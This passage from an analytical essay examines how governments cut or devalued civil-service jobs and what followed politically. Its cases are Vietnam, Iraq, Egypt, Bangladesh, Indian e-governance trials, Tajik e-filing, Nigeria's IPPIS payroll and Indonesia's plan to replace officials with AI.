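Vietnam paid well for these departures, at least for older staff. Under the draft terms in Viet Nam News' *VNĐ130 trillion needed to support public sector overhaul* (2024), an official who had 30 years' service and was four years from retirement would receive:

- 48 months' salary for leaving 48 months early
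- 20 months' salary, at five months for each of the four years
- 10 months' salary for length of service

The official would receive 78 months' salary for retiring early and keep a full pension, compared with 48 months' salary for staying in the job. This helps explain why people volunteered. One 54-year-old ministry official told the Taipei Times (2025) that early retirement would bring about US$100,000 and an escape from a "complicated political environment". State media, by contrast, laid off several journalists with little notice, and one television producer with 12 years in the job became a taxi driver.

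By 30 June 2025 the government had paid nearly 27 trillion dong to 25,611 people, according to Dao (2025), *VND27 trillion spent on compensation for 25,600 civil servants*. That is about a billion dong each, or roughly US$41,000. At that rate, compensating everyone who left in 2025 would have cost about 220 trillion dong, well above the home affairs ministry's first estimate of 130 trillion, although many probably left on less generous terms. VGP's *Legislature approves US$1.7 bln to support officials affected by overhaul*, on the government's news site, gives an allocation of only 44 trillion dong for voluntary retirement.

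The ministry expected the plan to save 113 trillion dong over five years. At that rate, and with no rehiring, a cost of 130 trillion takes almost six years to recover. A later rule, Decree 154, ended the one-off terms and aims to prevent mass retirement by requiring plans for replacing staff, according to the provincial newspaper Báo Nghệ An. Haltiwanger and Singh's findings on rehiring suggest that this was a sensible precaution.

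Closing the districts moved their work to the communes. Officials in An Giang province counted nearly 1,600 transferred tasks. Viet Nam News' *The district tier disappeared, but the work did not* (2026) describes a commune official who used to cover one policy area and now covers five, none of which she had handled before. Weekend work has become routine in her office. One commune in Cà Mau province still dealt with almost 99% of its 4,325 applications on time in 2025, according to a local survey. Workloads range from 303 applications per commune official in the largest cities to 138 in the mountains, so the same percentage cut would hurt some places far more than others.

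Software seems to have played only a small part in Vietnam's cuts so far. People left because the state abolished their offices or offered them money to go. Staffing now depends partly on "digital transformation requirements", alongside workload and performance, and Le Courrier du Vietnam's *La technologie aide à façonner une administration locale* (2026) credits technology with making local administration more responsive to citizens. Vietnam cut jobs first and now hopes that digital systems will help the remaining officials cope, whereas a government that planned automation carefully would introduce the systems before cutting jobs.

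No large protests have followed Vietnam's reform. The state-controlled press might not report smaller ones, and the police would deal harshly with organisers. Many of those who left also received more than they would have earned by staying. But it is too early to call the reform politically safe, since Lan and Zhu found that distrust in China persisted a decade after the layoffs there.

### Iraq dismisses an army

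In May 2003, weeks after an American-led invasion overthrew Saddam Hussein, the occupation authority in Iraq under the American diplomat Paul Bremer issued two orders a week apart. The first removed senior members of the ruling Baath Party from public jobs, and the second dissolved the army, the defence ministry and several security services. The army had nearly 400,000 men on paper, many of them conscripts. The purge of party members removed between about 20,000 and 100,000 civilians, depending on the estimate, including teachers and engineers who had needed party rank to advance.

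The 2003 order dissolving Iraq's army promised soldiers only a single termination payment. Former soldiers demonstrated in Baghdad, and in June American troops shot two of them dead. The occupation authority then announced monthly payments to most former soldiers, but not to senior Baathists. An insurgency grew through the summer and lasted for years. Former officers helped organise it, and some later joined the Islamic State group.

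The insurgency in Iraq does not prove that sudden dismissal leads to violence, because any of three other conditions might have produced it even if every soldier had kept his pay. Foreign troops occupied the country, looters had emptied arms depots, and the Sunni Arab minority had just lost its dominant position in the state. Bremer argued that the army had already dissolved itself, because the soldiers had deserted during the invasion. That is largely true, but a government can still recall and pay soldiers who have gone home, and Bremer told them in his order that it would not.

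Iraq is weak evidence of how dismissed clerks would react, because clerks don't have military training or know where the weapons are. But the difference between losing a post and being shut out of the state matters for clerks too. Vietnam's retired officials keep their pensions and standing, while Iraq's senior Baathists lost their posts and any prospect of another under the new order, so they had little reason to want it to last. The purge also removed experienced administrators just when the new authorities needed people to run payrolls and public services.

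### Egypt's promise to its graduates

Unlike Iraq, Egypt withdrew state jobs over decades, and the people who lost out had never held one. In the early 1960s President Nasser's government guaranteed a state job to every university graduate, and it soon extended the promise to graduates of technical secondary schools. As more people finished school, the promise became too expensive. The government let state firms opt out in the late 1970s and made graduates wait longer for the remaining posts. By the mid-1990s the wait was around a decade, which made the guarantee almost worthless, although no government had dared to abolish it openly.

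Existing employees kept their state jobs, but people still waiting for one received no compensation for losing the prospect of it. Many of those waiting took informal work in the meantime. Women probably lost the most, since private employers were much less willing to hire them.

In January and February 2011, 18 days of mass protest forced President Mubarak to resign. Scholars disagree about how much the loss of guaranteed state jobs contributed. Those who think it mattered point out that education expanded while secure work for the educated shrank, so each year more graduates had no prospect of the jobs their parents had held. Egypt's rulers also acted as though state jobs mattered. In its last days, Mubarak's government promised public employees a 15% pay rise, and later governments gave permanent contracts to hundreds of thousands of temporary staff.

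The timing counts against this view. Egypt's job guarantee had been failing for more than 20 years without an uprising, and official unemployment was lower in 2010 than in 2005. The organisers called the first demonstration for Police Day to protest against police brutality, soon after a rigged parliamentary election and days after Tunisia's president had fled. The army then declined to put the protests down. Morocco's experience also counts against this view. Unemployed graduates there have demonstrated for state jobs since the 1990s, often outside parliament, and the monarchy has survived.

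The erosion of Egypt's job guarantee is better understood as a background condition for the regime's fall. It probably increased the number of educated people with a grievance against the state and little to lose, but it can't explain why the regime fell in 2011 rather than in 1995. Judging by Egypt's experience, a government that lets software replace its retiring officials may see a long period of apparent calm while graduates bear the harm. Whether a revolt follows depends on other factors.

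### Bangladesh and a quota for a few posts

Bangladesh's 2024 dispute over state jobs was about who would get them, not about cuts. For decades the state had reserved 56% of civil service posts for particular groups, including 30% for the descendants of those who fought for independence in 1971. Many students saw this quota as a reward for families close to the ruling party, the Awami League. Sheikh Hasina's government abolished the quotas for the upper grades in 2018 after student protests, but a court restored the 30% quota in June 2024.

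According to press reports at the time, about 400,000 graduates competed for some 3,000 posts a year. On those figures, the quota reserved about 900 posts and lowered the average chance for a candidate outside the favoured group from 0.75% to about 0.53%, or about a fifth of a percentage point. This may overstate the effect, because the state had often filled unused quota places from the general list. Tamil Nadu's freeze also harmed far more people than the number of lost posts would suggest, but the damage there was to careers.

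The protests began in early July 2024. In mid-July the ruling party's student wing attacked demonstrators and the police opened fire. The government then shut down the internet and imposed a curfew. On 21 July the Supreme Court granted most of the students' demands, cutting the descendants' quota to 5% and leaving 93% of posts open to merit. The protests resumed anyway, by then mainly over the killings, and protesters began demanding that Hasina resign. She fled to India on 5 August. The United Nations human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died.

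A dispute over access to state jobs started this crisis, but the government still fell two weeks after the concession on jobs. Hasina had been in power for 15 years, the main opposition had boycotted the January election, prices were rising fast, and the army was unwilling to keep shooting civilians. In 2018, she had given way to protests over the same quotas after much less bloodshed, and she governed for another six years. The government's response probably explains most of the difference in outcome.

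Bangladesh also qualifies Zhu's argument that scattered people get little from the state. Many applicants for state jobs there were students who shared campuses and halls of residence, so they were less scattered than they might seem, and they organised faster than most trade unions could have. Applicants studying alone at home would have found it harder to organise.

### Pay, force and the size of the cut

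| Case | Speed | Who bore the loss | Compensation | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, late 1990s to early 2000s | Several years | Employees of state firms | Low allowances, pension credit | Many local protests, lasting distrust, no change of regime |
| Vietnam, since 2025 | Most departures in one year | Employees, many near retirement | Generous for older officials, poor for some others | No large protests so far |
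| Iraq, 2003 | Days | Soldiers and senior party members | Late, and none for senior Baathists | Insurgency under foreign occupation |
| Egypt, from the late 1970s | Decades | Applicants | None | Regime fell in 2011, for disputed reasons |
| Bangladesh, 2024 | One court ruling | Applicants outside the quota | None, then a concession | Government fell within weeks |

Neither the size nor the speed of a cut predicts its political consequences well. China removed tens of millions of jobs and its regime survived, while a dispute over perhaps 900 posts a year helped bring down the government of Bangladesh. Vietnam moved quickly without visible trouble, and Egypt moved so slowly that hardly anyone noticed for years.

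In these cases, the governments that survived large cuts paid the people who lost jobs, though sometimes badly, and had police and soldiers who obeyed them. Where governments fell, the people who lost out had received nothing, many of them were young and educated, and the security forces eventually refused to protect the ruler. Iraq partly fits this pattern because the occupiers dismissed the forces a government would normally rely on and were slow to pay them.

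The role of soldiers in this pattern is almost self-evident, because a ruler whose army stays loyal seldom falls to protesters, whatever their cause. The role of compensation is more informative but hard to separate from that of repression. China and Vietnam compensated people and also punished those who organised, so neither case shows whether compensation alone would have kept the peace. Some cases also break the pattern. Morocco's unemployed graduates had no compensation either, and candidates in Tamil Nadu lost years of work without an uprising.

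Compensation is also much easier to arrange for employees than for applicants. Vietnam's ministries know whom they are paying to leave, but in Bangladesh nobody could have known which 900 of the 400,000 graduates would have won the reserved posts. Splitting the value of those posts among all 400,000 would have given each almost nothing. So a government that cuts by attrition avoids severance pay but has no simple way to compensate the people who lose out.

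## Controlled trials of digital government

Dismissals and hiring freezes reduce the number of government jobs, but a computer system can also leave officials in place while removing some of the money or influence their jobs gave them. Controlled trials, which randomly choose the places that get the system, show this more clearly than any country's history can. The trials below all took place before 2020 and tested payment platforms, fingerprint readers and online forms, not AI.

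### Wages that pass through an official

Two of the largest trials concern India's public works programme, which guarantees each rural household 100 days of paid manual work a year. The state pays the wages, but village officials record who worked and used to handle much of the money. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, give the example of a worker who earned 100 rupees. The official reports 150, hands over 90 and keeps 60. Of that 60, 50 comes from the government and only 10 from the worker, who may therefore never notice. An official can also report work by people who did none or who don't exist.

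Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India, tried to stop this with smartcards. The state recorded workers' and pensioners' fingerprints and gave them cards linked to bank accounts. To collect money, a person put the card into a small machine and pressed a finger on it, and a local woman working for the bank's contractor paid out the cash. Muralidharan and colleagues randomly chose which subdistricts got the system first. They compared 112 early subdistricts with 45 that waited at least two years, in an area with 19 million people.

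After two years, only about half of payments in the early subdistricts went through the new system. Even so, households there earned 24% more from the public works programme, while the government spent no more than elsewhere. Workers also got their wages six to ten days sooner. Leakage, the share of money that never reached the people it was meant for, fell by 12.7 percentage points, or 41%. In the state's pension scheme, where leakage was already lower, it fell by 2.8 points. For the public works programme in the districts studied, the new system cost about $4 million a year and cut leakage by an estimated $38.5 million.

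Most of the gain came from people whose names officials had been using without giving them work or pay. Once those people had cards, officials could no longer collect money in their names, and apparently responded by giving them real work. Spending caps probably stopped officials from inventing more claims to make up the loss. Leakage fell only among households that held cards, while payments became faster for everyone in the villages that had switched. This suggests that the fingerprints prevented the theft and the new payment agents reduced the delays. But cards were not assigned to households at random, so this part of the evidence is weaker.

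*E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial, run with the government of Bihar, one of India's poorest states, that changed how money reached village councils. Under the old system, each council received an advance. When it ran out, the council asked the block, the next level of government, for more, and the block passed the request to the district for approval. The council only had to declare that it had spent the last advance, without naming the workers, and officials entered the names in a public database months later. Refilling an account took three months on average. In the trial, the village official entered the workers' names and wages into a computer, and the state transferred exactly that sum without approval from the block or district. The trial ran from September 2012 to March 2013 in 69 of 195 blocks, which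 together had 33 million people.

In theory, the reform could have increased theft. A village official who stole 100 might have had to pay superiors 50 to approve the next advance. Without the need for their approval, the official would keep the whole 100. Village heads estimated that such payments took 21 to 30% of all programme spending. On the other hand, auditors could now check the names soon after the work was done, before villagers had moved away or forgotten the details.

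The better audits evidently mattered more. Programme spending in the reformed blocks was 24% lower than in the others. A survey of 9,670 households found no fall in the work people did, and surveyors found as many roads, ponds and other projects as in the other blocks. The researchers also matched the names of over six million supposed workers against a census, and found about 5% fewer unmatched names in the reformed blocks. That probably understates the fall in invented workers, because misspelt names fail to match too.

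But villagers in Bihar gained almost nothing, and they waited much longer for their wages. In the first months, the wait was 46 days longer than the 70 days usual elsewhere. The bank let small payment requests pile up before processing them, and village officials put off the trip to the block office, where the computers were.

### What officials lost, and how they fought back

Bihar required officials who ran the programme to declare their personal wealth, so the researchers could estimate what the reform cost those officials. During the trial, the median village or block official in the reformed areas declared 10% less in cash, savings, jewellery and vehicles than officials elsewhere. District officials, who had lost their role entirely, declared about 40% less than those in districts outside the trial, but that figure is less reliable because the participating districts were not chosen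 at random.

Officials' estimated wealth losses at all three levels add up to 83% of the fall in programme spending. The match is probably partly luck, since officials reported their own wealth and the estimates have wide margins of error. But officials' wealth should not have fallen if the money had been going to villagers.

Even before the trial, district officials in Bihar had ignored a state instruction to refill village accounts automatically whenever the balance fell below 100,000 rupees, which is partly why the state decided to bypass them. In December 2012, village officials went on strike for two weeks as soon as delayed funds arrived from Delhi. Banerjee and colleagues do not give the reason, so the strike may have been unrelated to the reform.

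The officials' lobbying was more effective. They pointed out to the state government that spending had fallen and wages were late, and argued that the reform was destroying the programme. The household survey that would have provided evidence against this argument was not finished. The state cancelled the reform in April 2013, after seven months. One of the researchers, Santhosh Mathew, had headed the state's rural development department and helped to design the reform, so this account comes partly from the losing side. Still, the timing and the officials' declared losses make it believable.

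Andhra Pradesh also almost scrapped its smartcards, in 2013. Local officials had delayed the project by complaining of the problems it caused for beneficiaries, and they passed on far more bad stories about it than good ones. Political leaders began to have doubts. The state kept the cards partly because of the trial's results, including the finding that 90% of the public works participants who had used the system preferred it to the old one.

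The reform in Andhra Pradesh may have survived, while Bihar's did not, because of who received the recovered money. In Andhra Pradesh it went to workers, who could see that they were better off. In Bihar it went to the national treasury and workers got only longer delays, so they had little reason to defend the reform. Andhra Pradesh was also better governed and put more senior officials' time into the project, so the comparison can't show that who received the money made the difference. Another explanation, suggested by Muralidharan and colleagues, is that leakage in Andhra Pradesh was still about 20% after the reform, so officials could still make money from the programme and had less reason to destroy it.

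In both states, officials fought the reforms from inside the administration through delay, lobbying and selective reporting. Their resistance ended one reform and almost ended the other, but it did not amount to destabilisation in any of the three senses used here.

### What a tax inspector knows

An official can also make money from information. In Tajikistan, small firms used to hand in tax returns in person, and each inspector dealt with the same firms every month. An inspector could help a firm hide income in return for a bribe, or demand money from an honest one. In 2012 the government introduced electronic filing, which ended most of these meetings.

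Okunogbe and Pouliquen (2022), in *Technology, Taxation, and Corruption*, studied 1,498 firms in the capital, Dushanbe. They couldn't force firms to file online, so they gave a randomly chosen group training and help with registration. In that group 93% of firms filed online, compared with 60% of the others. Firms in the group that got help spent 1.58 fewer hours a month on taxes. Only about a third of them had switched because of the help, so the researchers calculated

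effect of online filing = difference between groups / difference in take-up

which gives about 4.7 hours a month, or 40% of the time firms spent on taxes.

On average, online filing had no clear effect on the tax firms paid or the bribes they gave. But it roughly doubled tax payments among the half of firms that the tax authority had scored as more likely to be evading tax. The other half seem to have paid less, and they were 15 percentage points less likely to pay any tax during the year, though both estimates are imprecise.

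Okunogbe and Pouliquen think that inspectors had been helping the riskier firms to pay less, and that this stopped when the meetings did. The fall in payments among the other firms has two possible explanations. Inspectors may have known enough about local businesses to stop them from declaring too little, in which case the state lost revenue it was owed. Or they may have forced honest firms to overpay to meet collection targets, as some owners claimed, in which case the fall was a relief to taxpayers. The data can't separate these explanations.

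Bribery also appears to have fallen among the low-risk firms, but the estimated fall of 59 percentage points can't be right, because only about 14% of such firms in the comparison group had paid a bribe by the same measure.

The tax gains faded as firms went back to filing on paper, which they were free to do. Within six months, 22% of the high-risk firms that got help had given up online filing, compared with 9% of the low-risk ones. The firms that had benefited from the old relationship with inspectors returned to it by choice, so inspectors did not need to sabotage the system.

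### Nurses who stay at home

Some public employees are paid for hours they don't work, which is worth a good deal to a nurse with a private practice. In Rajasthan, India, the district health administration and a local charity recorded whether government nurses were at their posts, and the administration threatened to cut the pay of the worst absentees. Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Rachel Glennerster reported in 2008 that attendance rose sharply at first, but local health administrators then excused more and more absences as "exempt days", and after about a year and a half the scheme had no effect. Muralidharan and colleagues contrast this with schools run by a charity, where time-stamped photographs and pay linked to attendance improved teachers' attendance and pupils' test scores.

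Karnataka, in the south, installed fingerprint readers in rural health centres. Iqbal Dhaliwal and Rema Hanna found that attendance by medical staff rose by about 15%, although officials at every level were reluctant to punish absentees for fear of trouble with the staff. That fear had some basis. Staff in the monitored centres were less satisfied with their jobs, and the centres found it harder to recruit nurses, pharmacists and laboratory technicians, because the freedom to stay away had in effect been a benefit of the job.

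According to the World Bank, mobile phone monitoring combined with incentives has reduced absenteeism in India, Pakistan and Uganda. The Bank also warns that heavy monitoring can demotivate staff, and that doctors who show up for work do not necessarily treat patients well.

These schemes were easier to undo than the payment systems because they depended on a manager to enforce them. A fingerprint reader records an absence, but an administrator has to cut the pay, and a sympathetic one can excuse the nurse. In Bihar the computer sent no wage money until the official had entered names. Local officials could delay using it, but to regain their old powers they had to persuade the state government to switch it off. Automation that acts on a rule therefore tends to move the dispute from the local office to the capital, where the officials need political allies.

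### Checks that shut out the poor

A strict identity check can also refuse people who are entitled to help. Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit and 900 of them are genuine. A fingerprint reader that stops 90% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine ones prevents 90 frauds but turns away 45 people who may have no other income. Genuine claimants can be rejected because manual work wears away fingerprints and rural internet connections often fail.

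Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied identity checks introduced for subsidised food in Jharkhand, a poor state in eastern India. They combined a randomised trial with later statewide changes. Corruption fell, but between 1.5 and 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to the subsidised food at some point during the reforms.

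The reform first required households to identify themselves by fingerprint. This alone did not reduce leakage, but it did cut the benefits of people who had not linked their ration cards to the national identity system. The state then used the electronic records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Leakage fell sharply, and so did the amount of food that families received. If a dealer had sold some grain illegally, the state now sent less the following month, and the dealer could pass part of the loss on to customers.

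Andhra Pradesh avoided most of this harm because it kept paying people without cards, using paper records. The researchers at first saw this as a loophole, since it also let some invented workers stay on the lists, but later concluded that it had probably protected the people the programme was for. In a later review of both states, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar recommend safeguards such as offline alternatives, and using fingerprint checks first to make benefits easier to collect and only then to try to save money.

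A ration dealer or village clerk with discretion can steal, but can also hand over grain to a neighbour whose card doesn't work. A system that removes this discretion prevents both the theft and the help. It may also give officials an argument against it. In Bihar, officials opposed the reform because of their own losses, but they argued to the state government that workers were being paid late.

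### From a trial to a whole government

Results like these may shrink when a government adopts a system everywhere. Trial areas tend to get more attention and equipment. Bihar rushed computers, generators and data-entry operators to its reformed blocks, yet fewer than 20% of the village councils there had used the system by December 2012, and about 60% had by April 2013. The Andhra Pradesh trial began in 2010, four years after the state first launched smartcards and after it had solved the main problems in other districts. A government that introduced the same system everywhere in the first year would face all those problems at once.

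Officials have longer to find ways around a permanent system than a trial, and more of them have a reason to try. A trial can also exaggerate the benefit if officials who can't steal in one block steal more in the next. The researchers in Bihar checked for this by comparing the unreformed blocks with neighbouring blocks in districts outside the trial, and found no extra spending in the unreformed blocks.

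India's national rollout suggests that the savings, at least, need not shrink much at scale. Between 2012 and 2015 the national government introduced a similar payment system for public works in nearly every state, partly because of the Bihar results. Districts joined at different times, so Banerjee and colleagues compared those that had joined with those that had not. Spending on wages fell by 19% and stayed lower for several years. Allowing for each district's own trend reduces the fall to about 14%. The researchers had no household survey this time, so they can't rule out that some of the savings came from people getting less work. The national system also differed from Bihar's, since it paid money directly into workers' accounts and officials had to enter the data only once.

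The national reform probably lasted because the central government both paid for the programme and imposed the system. Delhi bore the cost of stolen wages, while the officials who lost income had their influence in state capitals. In many low-income countries, one small government both funds the programme and acts as the officials' patron, so no higher authority can impose the change.

Resistance also comes from people who were not stealing. In World Bank surveys in Ethiopia, Kosovo and the Argentine province of Mendoza, public employees named resistance by managers and staff to new ways of working as a major obstacle to technology. Most of those who resisted probably had no illegal income to protect.

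### The same posts, worth less

None of these trials was designed to measure how many people the state employed. In Andhra Pradesh, Bihar and Tajikistan, the researchers measured money, time, access and bribes. The Tajik government hoped that online filing would free tax officials for more useful work, but the trial recorded only the time firms saved. In Andhra Pradesh, the cost estimate leaves out the hours of officials who used to hand out the money. The closest result to one about staffing came from Karnataka, where monitored health centres had difficulty recruiting, but the state wanted to fill those vacancies. Auditors' reports in Bihar led to about 1.4 dismissals for every 100 audits, but those were punishments for misconduct.

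If anything, the systems created work. Officials in Bihar's reformed blocks had to enter the same names twice, once to get the money and once for the public database. In Andhra Pradesh, the job of paying people moved from post office staff and village officials to women hired by the banks' contractors. The rules said these women should not be related to village officials, but officials still tried to influence who got the jobs. The reform therefore replaced one source of patronage with a smaller one.

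The trials therefore show that software can make a post less valuable without abolishing it. The hypothetical official described earlier earns 100 from the state and could earn about 83 in a private job. If the post also brings in 40 in stolen wages or bribes, it is worth 57 more than the private job. A payment system that halves the illegal income cuts this advantage by about a third, to 37, without changing the wage or the number of officials.

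If the official's political support falls in proportion, its value to the ruler drops from 90 to about 58. That is below the 80 an official needed to keep the job once software could do the work, so a post that was safe is now at risk. Digital payments could therefore make later job cuts more attractive to a ruler who has used the posts as rewards. But a ruler who saw this coming might stop the payment system instead, as Bihar's government did.

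## Did earlier computerisation shrink the civil service?

None of the trials was designed to count staff, but governments have been buying computers for decades, so their own records are a better source of evidence on whether computers affected jobs. These records show that governments removed nonexistent employees from payrolls, gave managers new titles and let posts lapse as people left. No government in the cases below dismissed a large share of its clerks because a computer had taken over their work.

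### How far the systems have spread

The World Bank's *GovTech Maturity Index 2025* (2025) scores governments in 197 economies from 0 to 1 on 48 indicators, such as whether they have online tax filing, a data protection law and a payroll system linked to personnel records. It sorts them into four groups, from A (the most digital) to D. Group A grew from 35% of economies in 2022 to 41% in 2025, and more than three-quarters of all economies now offer online tax filing and electronic payments. Egypt, Jordan, India, Indonesia, Bangladesh and Kenya are all in group A, so digital systems have reached several countries where people compete hard for state jobs.

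Low-income countries are falling behind. Their average score fell from 0.323 to 0.300 between 2022 and 2025, while that of upper-middle-income countries rose from 0.552 to 0.604. Of the 26 low-income countries, 22 are in groups C and D. In about 11% of economies, the government reported a working payroll system in 2022 but not in 2025, and the same happened with personnel systems in about 10%. Most of these economies are fragile or conflict-affected states.

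The scores are probably too high for many governments. A ministry can have a payroll system and still pay half its staff from a paper list. Officials in 158 economies answered the survey about their own systems, and only a few could give the Bank strong evidence of how much those systems were used.

### Headcounts and wage bills

Four countries from earlier sections show no tendency for more digital governments to have smaller or shrinking payrolls. We would expect that pattern if computers had reduced staff.

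| Country | Digital group in 2025 | What happened to the payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | A | About 13% more citizens in public jobs in 2025 than in 2016 |
| Indonesia | A | About 7% fewer permanent civil servants in December 2021 than in June 2019 |
| Vietnam | B | About a tenth of the workforce left in 2025, after the state closed offices and paid people to go |
| Mozambique | C | Wage bill rose from under 5% of national income in 2000 to 15% in 2023 |

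Indonesia's fall looks the most likely to be an effect of computers, but the government was also replacing permanent civil servants with contract staff. *Statistik PNS Desember 2021* (2022), from the national civil service agency, BKN, counts just under 4 million permanent civil servants and describes this policy. The number of people at work therefore fell by less than 7%, if it fell at all.

Public employment declined across developing countries between 2000 and 2016, while digital systems were spreading. Gözgör, Bilgin and Zimmermann (2019), in *Public Employment Decline in Developing Countries in the 21st Century*, attribute the decline to global competition, the opposite of what Rodrik's insurance theory predicts. Trade, computer use and budget pressure all changed in those years, so it is hard to attribute the decline to any one of them.

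No study seems to have isolated the effect of computers on the number of officials in a poorer country. The nearest attempt concerns Kenya. Okong'o and Kyobe (2019), in *E-Governance as an Alternative Antecedent to a Lean Public Sector*, used data on eight large ministries from 2004 to 2014 to estimate

log(size) = a + b × log(e-government share) + controls

Here size is a ministry's recurrent spending (wages and other running costs) relative to total personal income, and the e-government share is the share of the ministry's total spending that went on digital systems. The estimate of b was −0.295, which implies that a ministry that doubled its e-government share from 1% to 2% would become about 18% smaller.

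The estimate doesn't show that computers caused the difference. It covers spending, not staff, and rests on only 35 observations. It also pools all the ministries, although a ministry that pays thousands of teachers will have a large wage bill and a small computer budget whatever it does. The formula can create a link by itself, because it divides computer spending by total spending. If a ministry spends 1 on computers out of a total of 100, then hires more people and spends 1 out of 120, its e-government share falls from 1% to 0.83%. The data then appear to link less computing with a bigger ministry, even though computing had no effect on its size.

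Staffing can also affect computerisation. La Bella and Santoro (2025), in *The Modernization of Public Administration*, found that limits on hiring in Italy held back digital services in local government. If offices that lose staff also go digital more slowly, a simple comparison of more and less digital offices would hide any job losses caused by computers.

### How a payroll check finds ghost workers

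The clearest falls in payroll numbers come from digital checks for ghost workers. A hypothetical payroll of 1,000 names shows how a check works.

1. **Census.** Everyone on the payroll must appear in person with an identity document and a letter of appointment. Of the 1,000, 960 turn up.
2. **Fingerprints.** Staff record each person's fingerprints, and software compares them with all the others. It finds that ten people have enrolled under two names, which leaves 950.
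3. **Bank accounts.** Software compares the name on the payroll with the name the bank holds for the account. Thirty don't match. Twenty of these are misspellings or changed surnames, and ten are accounts that belong to someone else, perhaps because somebody sent a stand-in to the census.
4. **Removal.** The ministry stops paying 60 names: the 40 who never appeared, the ten duplicates and the ten with someone else's account. Fifteen of the 40 then prove that they were ill, on leave or posted somewhere remote, and get their pay back.

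The payroll has 45 fewer names, but the same number of people work in the office. Whoever collected those 45 salaries loses the money. The check also doesn't detect real people on the payroll who have never come to work, and it can't stop a payroll clerk from adding new names the following month.

Zambia's auditors found that ministries had paid more than $45 million between 2017 and 2021 to about 9,800 people they could not account for, according to OCCRP's *Zambia* (2022). Some of these "ghost workers" may have been officials who had died but were never removed from the payroll.

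### Nigeria's central payroll

Nigeria's federal government began moving its staff onto a single system, the Integrated Personnel and Payroll Information System (IPPIS), in April 2007. By late 2023 it handled the pay of 1,139,633 employees in 696 public bodies, according to Yusuf in *“Big Relief” as FEC Finally Exempts Universities, Polys, Others From IPPIS*.

The best-documented clean-up came in early 2016, when the finance ministry matched payroll records against the bank verification number, which links a Nigerian bank customer's accounts to their fingerprints. DW's *Nigeria government sacks 23,846 'ghost' workers* (2016) describes payroll names that did not match the names on the accounts, and people who drew several salaries. The ministry removed 23,846 names, about 2% of the later total of 1.14 million employees. The February wage bill was 2.293 billion naira (about $11.5 million) lower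 than December's, or about 96,000 naira a month for each name removed.

Other announcements are harder to reconcile. The Eagle Online's *Ghost workers personnel cost FG saves N120b Idris* reports that the accountant-general, whose office runs the system, put its savings over the first ten years at 120 billion naira, a figure that covered more than ghost workers. By January 2019 a manager of the system claimed savings of 206 billion from ghost workers, according to Nairametrics' *Ghost workers blocked financial leakages saved N206 billion for FG* (2019). The 2016 clean-up could explain about 80 billion of that, if nobody it removed had got back on the payroll. News Express' *IPPIS uncovers 60000 ghost workers in FG payroll* reports a minister's figure of 60,000 ghost workers. When the police joined the system, their payroll fell from 371,800 to 291,685 people, and MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news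 site, reported the difference as more than 80,000 ghost officers. Some of the difference may have come from an outdated starting figure or from officers who had not yet enrolled.

All the savings figures come from the government, mostly from the people who ran the system. Outside bodies that checked the payroll records found faults. In the report for 2019, the auditor-general found duplicate entries and 2,605 police officers who were due for retirement but still in the payroll data, according to *Multiple entries of more than 1,000 names on government payroll*, from the payroll trade body GPA. The anti-corruption commission found ghost workers in IPPIS in 2023, and a joint investigation the next year identified 587 suspects. In 2026 the commission obtained a court order to recover 941.9 million naira, according to GPA's *Final forfeiture order to recover N941.9m from IPPIS ghost workers*.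 That is less than 0.5% of the claimed savings, though a court can seize only what investigators trace. The system very likely saved money, but nobody outside government has established how much.

Lecturers resisted IPPIS. The Academic Staff Union of Universities argued that central control of pay violated the universities' legal autonomy and that the software could not handle visiting and part-time staff. Its strikes in 2020 and 2022 were partly about the system, and Legit.ng's *That's not the only issue* notes that the union also blamed the system for a shortage of lecturers. In December 2023 the cabinet exempted universities, polytechnics and colleges of education. According to the universities' regulator, NUC, the official reason was that vice-chancellors should not have to travel to Abuja to process salaries. The Explainer, a Nigerian news site, links the decision to the unions' protests.

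The cabinet also let these institutions recruit without clearance from the head of the civil service, according to ICIR's *FEC exempts varsities, polytechnics, others from IPPIS*. This freedom helps understaffed departments fill posts, but it could also help administrators hire their relatives. About 16 years after the system began, a well-organised group of educated state employees had won back local control of both pay and hiring.

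### Indian bank clerks and the computer

In India, the dispute over computers was about jobs from the start. In the 1960s, employees of the state life insurer in Calcutta guarded an office building to keep a computer out. Bank unions also campaigned against computers, into the 1980s. Most bank clerks were public employees by then, because the government had nationalised 14 large banks in 1969.

Banks had plenty of work that machines could do. Their branches and deposits had multiplied, and they had coped mostly by hiring, according to a committee report from the Reserve Bank of India (1989), the central bank. A committee that the Reserve Bank set up in July 1983 recommended introducing machines in stages. Bank employers and unions signed agreements in 1983 and 1987 that allowed a limited number of machines, with a promise that nobody would lose a job to them.

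Banks computerised slowly. In March 1990 the government told parliament that, after consulting the unions, it planned to computerise about 500 large branches within two or three years, and 6 to 7% of the 39,000 public-sector branches by 1994 (Parliament of India, 1990). The rest would still have been keeping their ledgers by hand. The unions were one reason for the slow pace, and the 1983 committee's report (Reserve Bank of India, 1984) gives two others, a lack of trained staff and poor infrastructure.

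The promise held in that banks didn't dismiss clerks when they introduced computers. But in 2000 and 2001, as public-sector banks computerised in earnest and faced private competitors, about 100,000 employees, roughly a tenth of the total, took voluntary retirement with compensation. The unions had protected existing clerks for most of their careers but could do much less for people who would have become clerks in the 2000s.

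### Indonesia's order to replace officials with AI

In November 2019 Indonesia's President Joko Widodo told business leaders that he had ordered ministers to replace two ranks of officials with AI. Reuters' *Indonesia aims to replace some top civil service jobs with AI* (2019) reported that he wanted it done in 2020, to cut the red tape that was holding back investment. The ranks were echelons III and IV, the heads of divisions and sections. They numbered 426,718, a tenth of permanent civil servants.

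The plan predated the remark about AI. In his inauguration speech in October, quoted in LAN's *Policy Brief Hasil Kajian Tahun 2021* (2022), the president said he wanted to cut management levels from four to two and replace the other two with "functional", or specialist, posts. Slides from Kementerian PANRB (2019), the ministry for administrative reform, set out the transfer to specialist posts three weeks before the remark about AI.

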